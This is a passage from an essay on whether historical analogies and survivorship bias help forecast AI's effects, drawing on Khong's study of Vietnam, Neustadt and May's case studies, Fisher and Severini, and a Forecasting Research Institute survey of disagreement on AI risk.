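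In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Khong found that analogies shaped how officials judged the stakes and each option's chance of success, rather than serving only as rhetoric. Officials took the Korean War as evidence that American troops could save South Vietnam, but that invading the North might bring in China. This helps to explain why President Johnson chose a large but limited war. George Ball, a senior diplomat, cited France's 1954 defeat in Vietnam to argue against escalation, but persuaded almost nobody. Officials tended to pick analogies for their surface likeness and to keep them when critics pointed out differences. One such difference was that North Korea had sent an army across a border, while many of the fighters in South Vietnam were local guerrillas.

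Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, collected similar mistakes in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, and officials thought of the pandemic of 1918. The government vaccinated some 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and a few hundred developed a rare form of paralysis. Neustadt and May advised officials to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then to list the similarities and differences between the old case and the new one. A list comparing AI with the atomic bomb would include secrecy and rivalry as similarities, and private ownership and ease of copying as differences.

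### A record that only survivors can write

Even a careful list of past cases has a bias that no historian can remove. It can include only events that humanity survived, because nobody would be left to write history after human extinction.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations each invent ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 1% chance of wiping out its inventors, about 904 civilisations survive all ten. If the chance is 20%, only about 107 survive. In both cases, historians in the surviving civilisations find the same record of ten dangerous technologies that their civilisation survived.

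Philosophers disagree about what survivors should conclude from having survived. Suppose a historian begins by thinking that a 1% risk and a 20% risk per technology are equally likely. By ordinary reasoning, surviving ten technologies is 8.4 times as likely at the lower level, so she becomes 89% confident in that level and puts the risk from the eleventh at about 3%. If she decides instead that survival is not evidence either way, because she could not have observed anything else, she stays at 50% and puts the risk at 10.5%. On either view, surviving all ten is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

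The bias applies fully only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. A war that killed a third of humanity would leave many people to record it, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is mostly unbiased evidence about the risk. Survivors can also count smaller accidents and near misses, such as false alarms, which are therefore a better guide to the danger than survival itself.

Survivorship bias also distorts the record of past predictions. Everyone who predicted human extinction by a date now past was wrong, but if any of them had been right, no one would be alive to check. Popular lists of failed prophets are also unreliable because they often include Norman Angell for a prediction he did not make.

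### Do people disagree about AI or about history?

The historical record can be read in many ways, so people's views of history may largely determine what they expect from AI. Fisher and Severini take this view. They divide writers into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They trace the dispute mainly to the time frame and trajectory that people assume, but the two camps also differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it.

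Fisher and Severini say that nobody can settle any of these questions by scientific proof. For example, the forecaster Theodore Modis's research supplied much of the data for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of ever-faster progress, but Modis thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve that will flatten out. An accelerating curve and an S-curve look alike until the S-curve begins to flatten. Modis has also been wrong when relying on an S-curve. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

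Fisher and Severini rely on a close reading of texts, without survey data, so they can show which assumptions writers make but not which ones cause the disagreement. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky only partly fits their argument. The two did disagree for mostly non-technical reasons, but when Yudkowsky set out his account of the origin of life and its importance, Hanson found nothing important to dispute. They agreed about much of the past and differed over which parts of it applied to AI.

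*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives stronger support. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI risk and others sceptical of it. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. They expected one of the best of these to close only about 5% of the gap. However, the groups gave fairly similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% and 30% respectively. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, as Fisher and Severini would expect, though 22 people are a very small sample.

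Evidence can help answer some of the remaining questions that Fisher and Severini treat as beyond its reach. Forecasters often don't need to know whether a machine is truly intelligent, because its effects depend on what it can do. Researchers can already measure some of what determines the pace of progress. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini cite, doubts that AI can outdo people at tasks with no clear measure of success, because it has to learn those tasks by imitating people. The tests of open-ended research that Kapoor and colleagues have begun could show whether he is right. Researchers could test the main claim by asking a large group about the history of technology, asking the same people about AI some months later, and checking how well the first answers predict the second.
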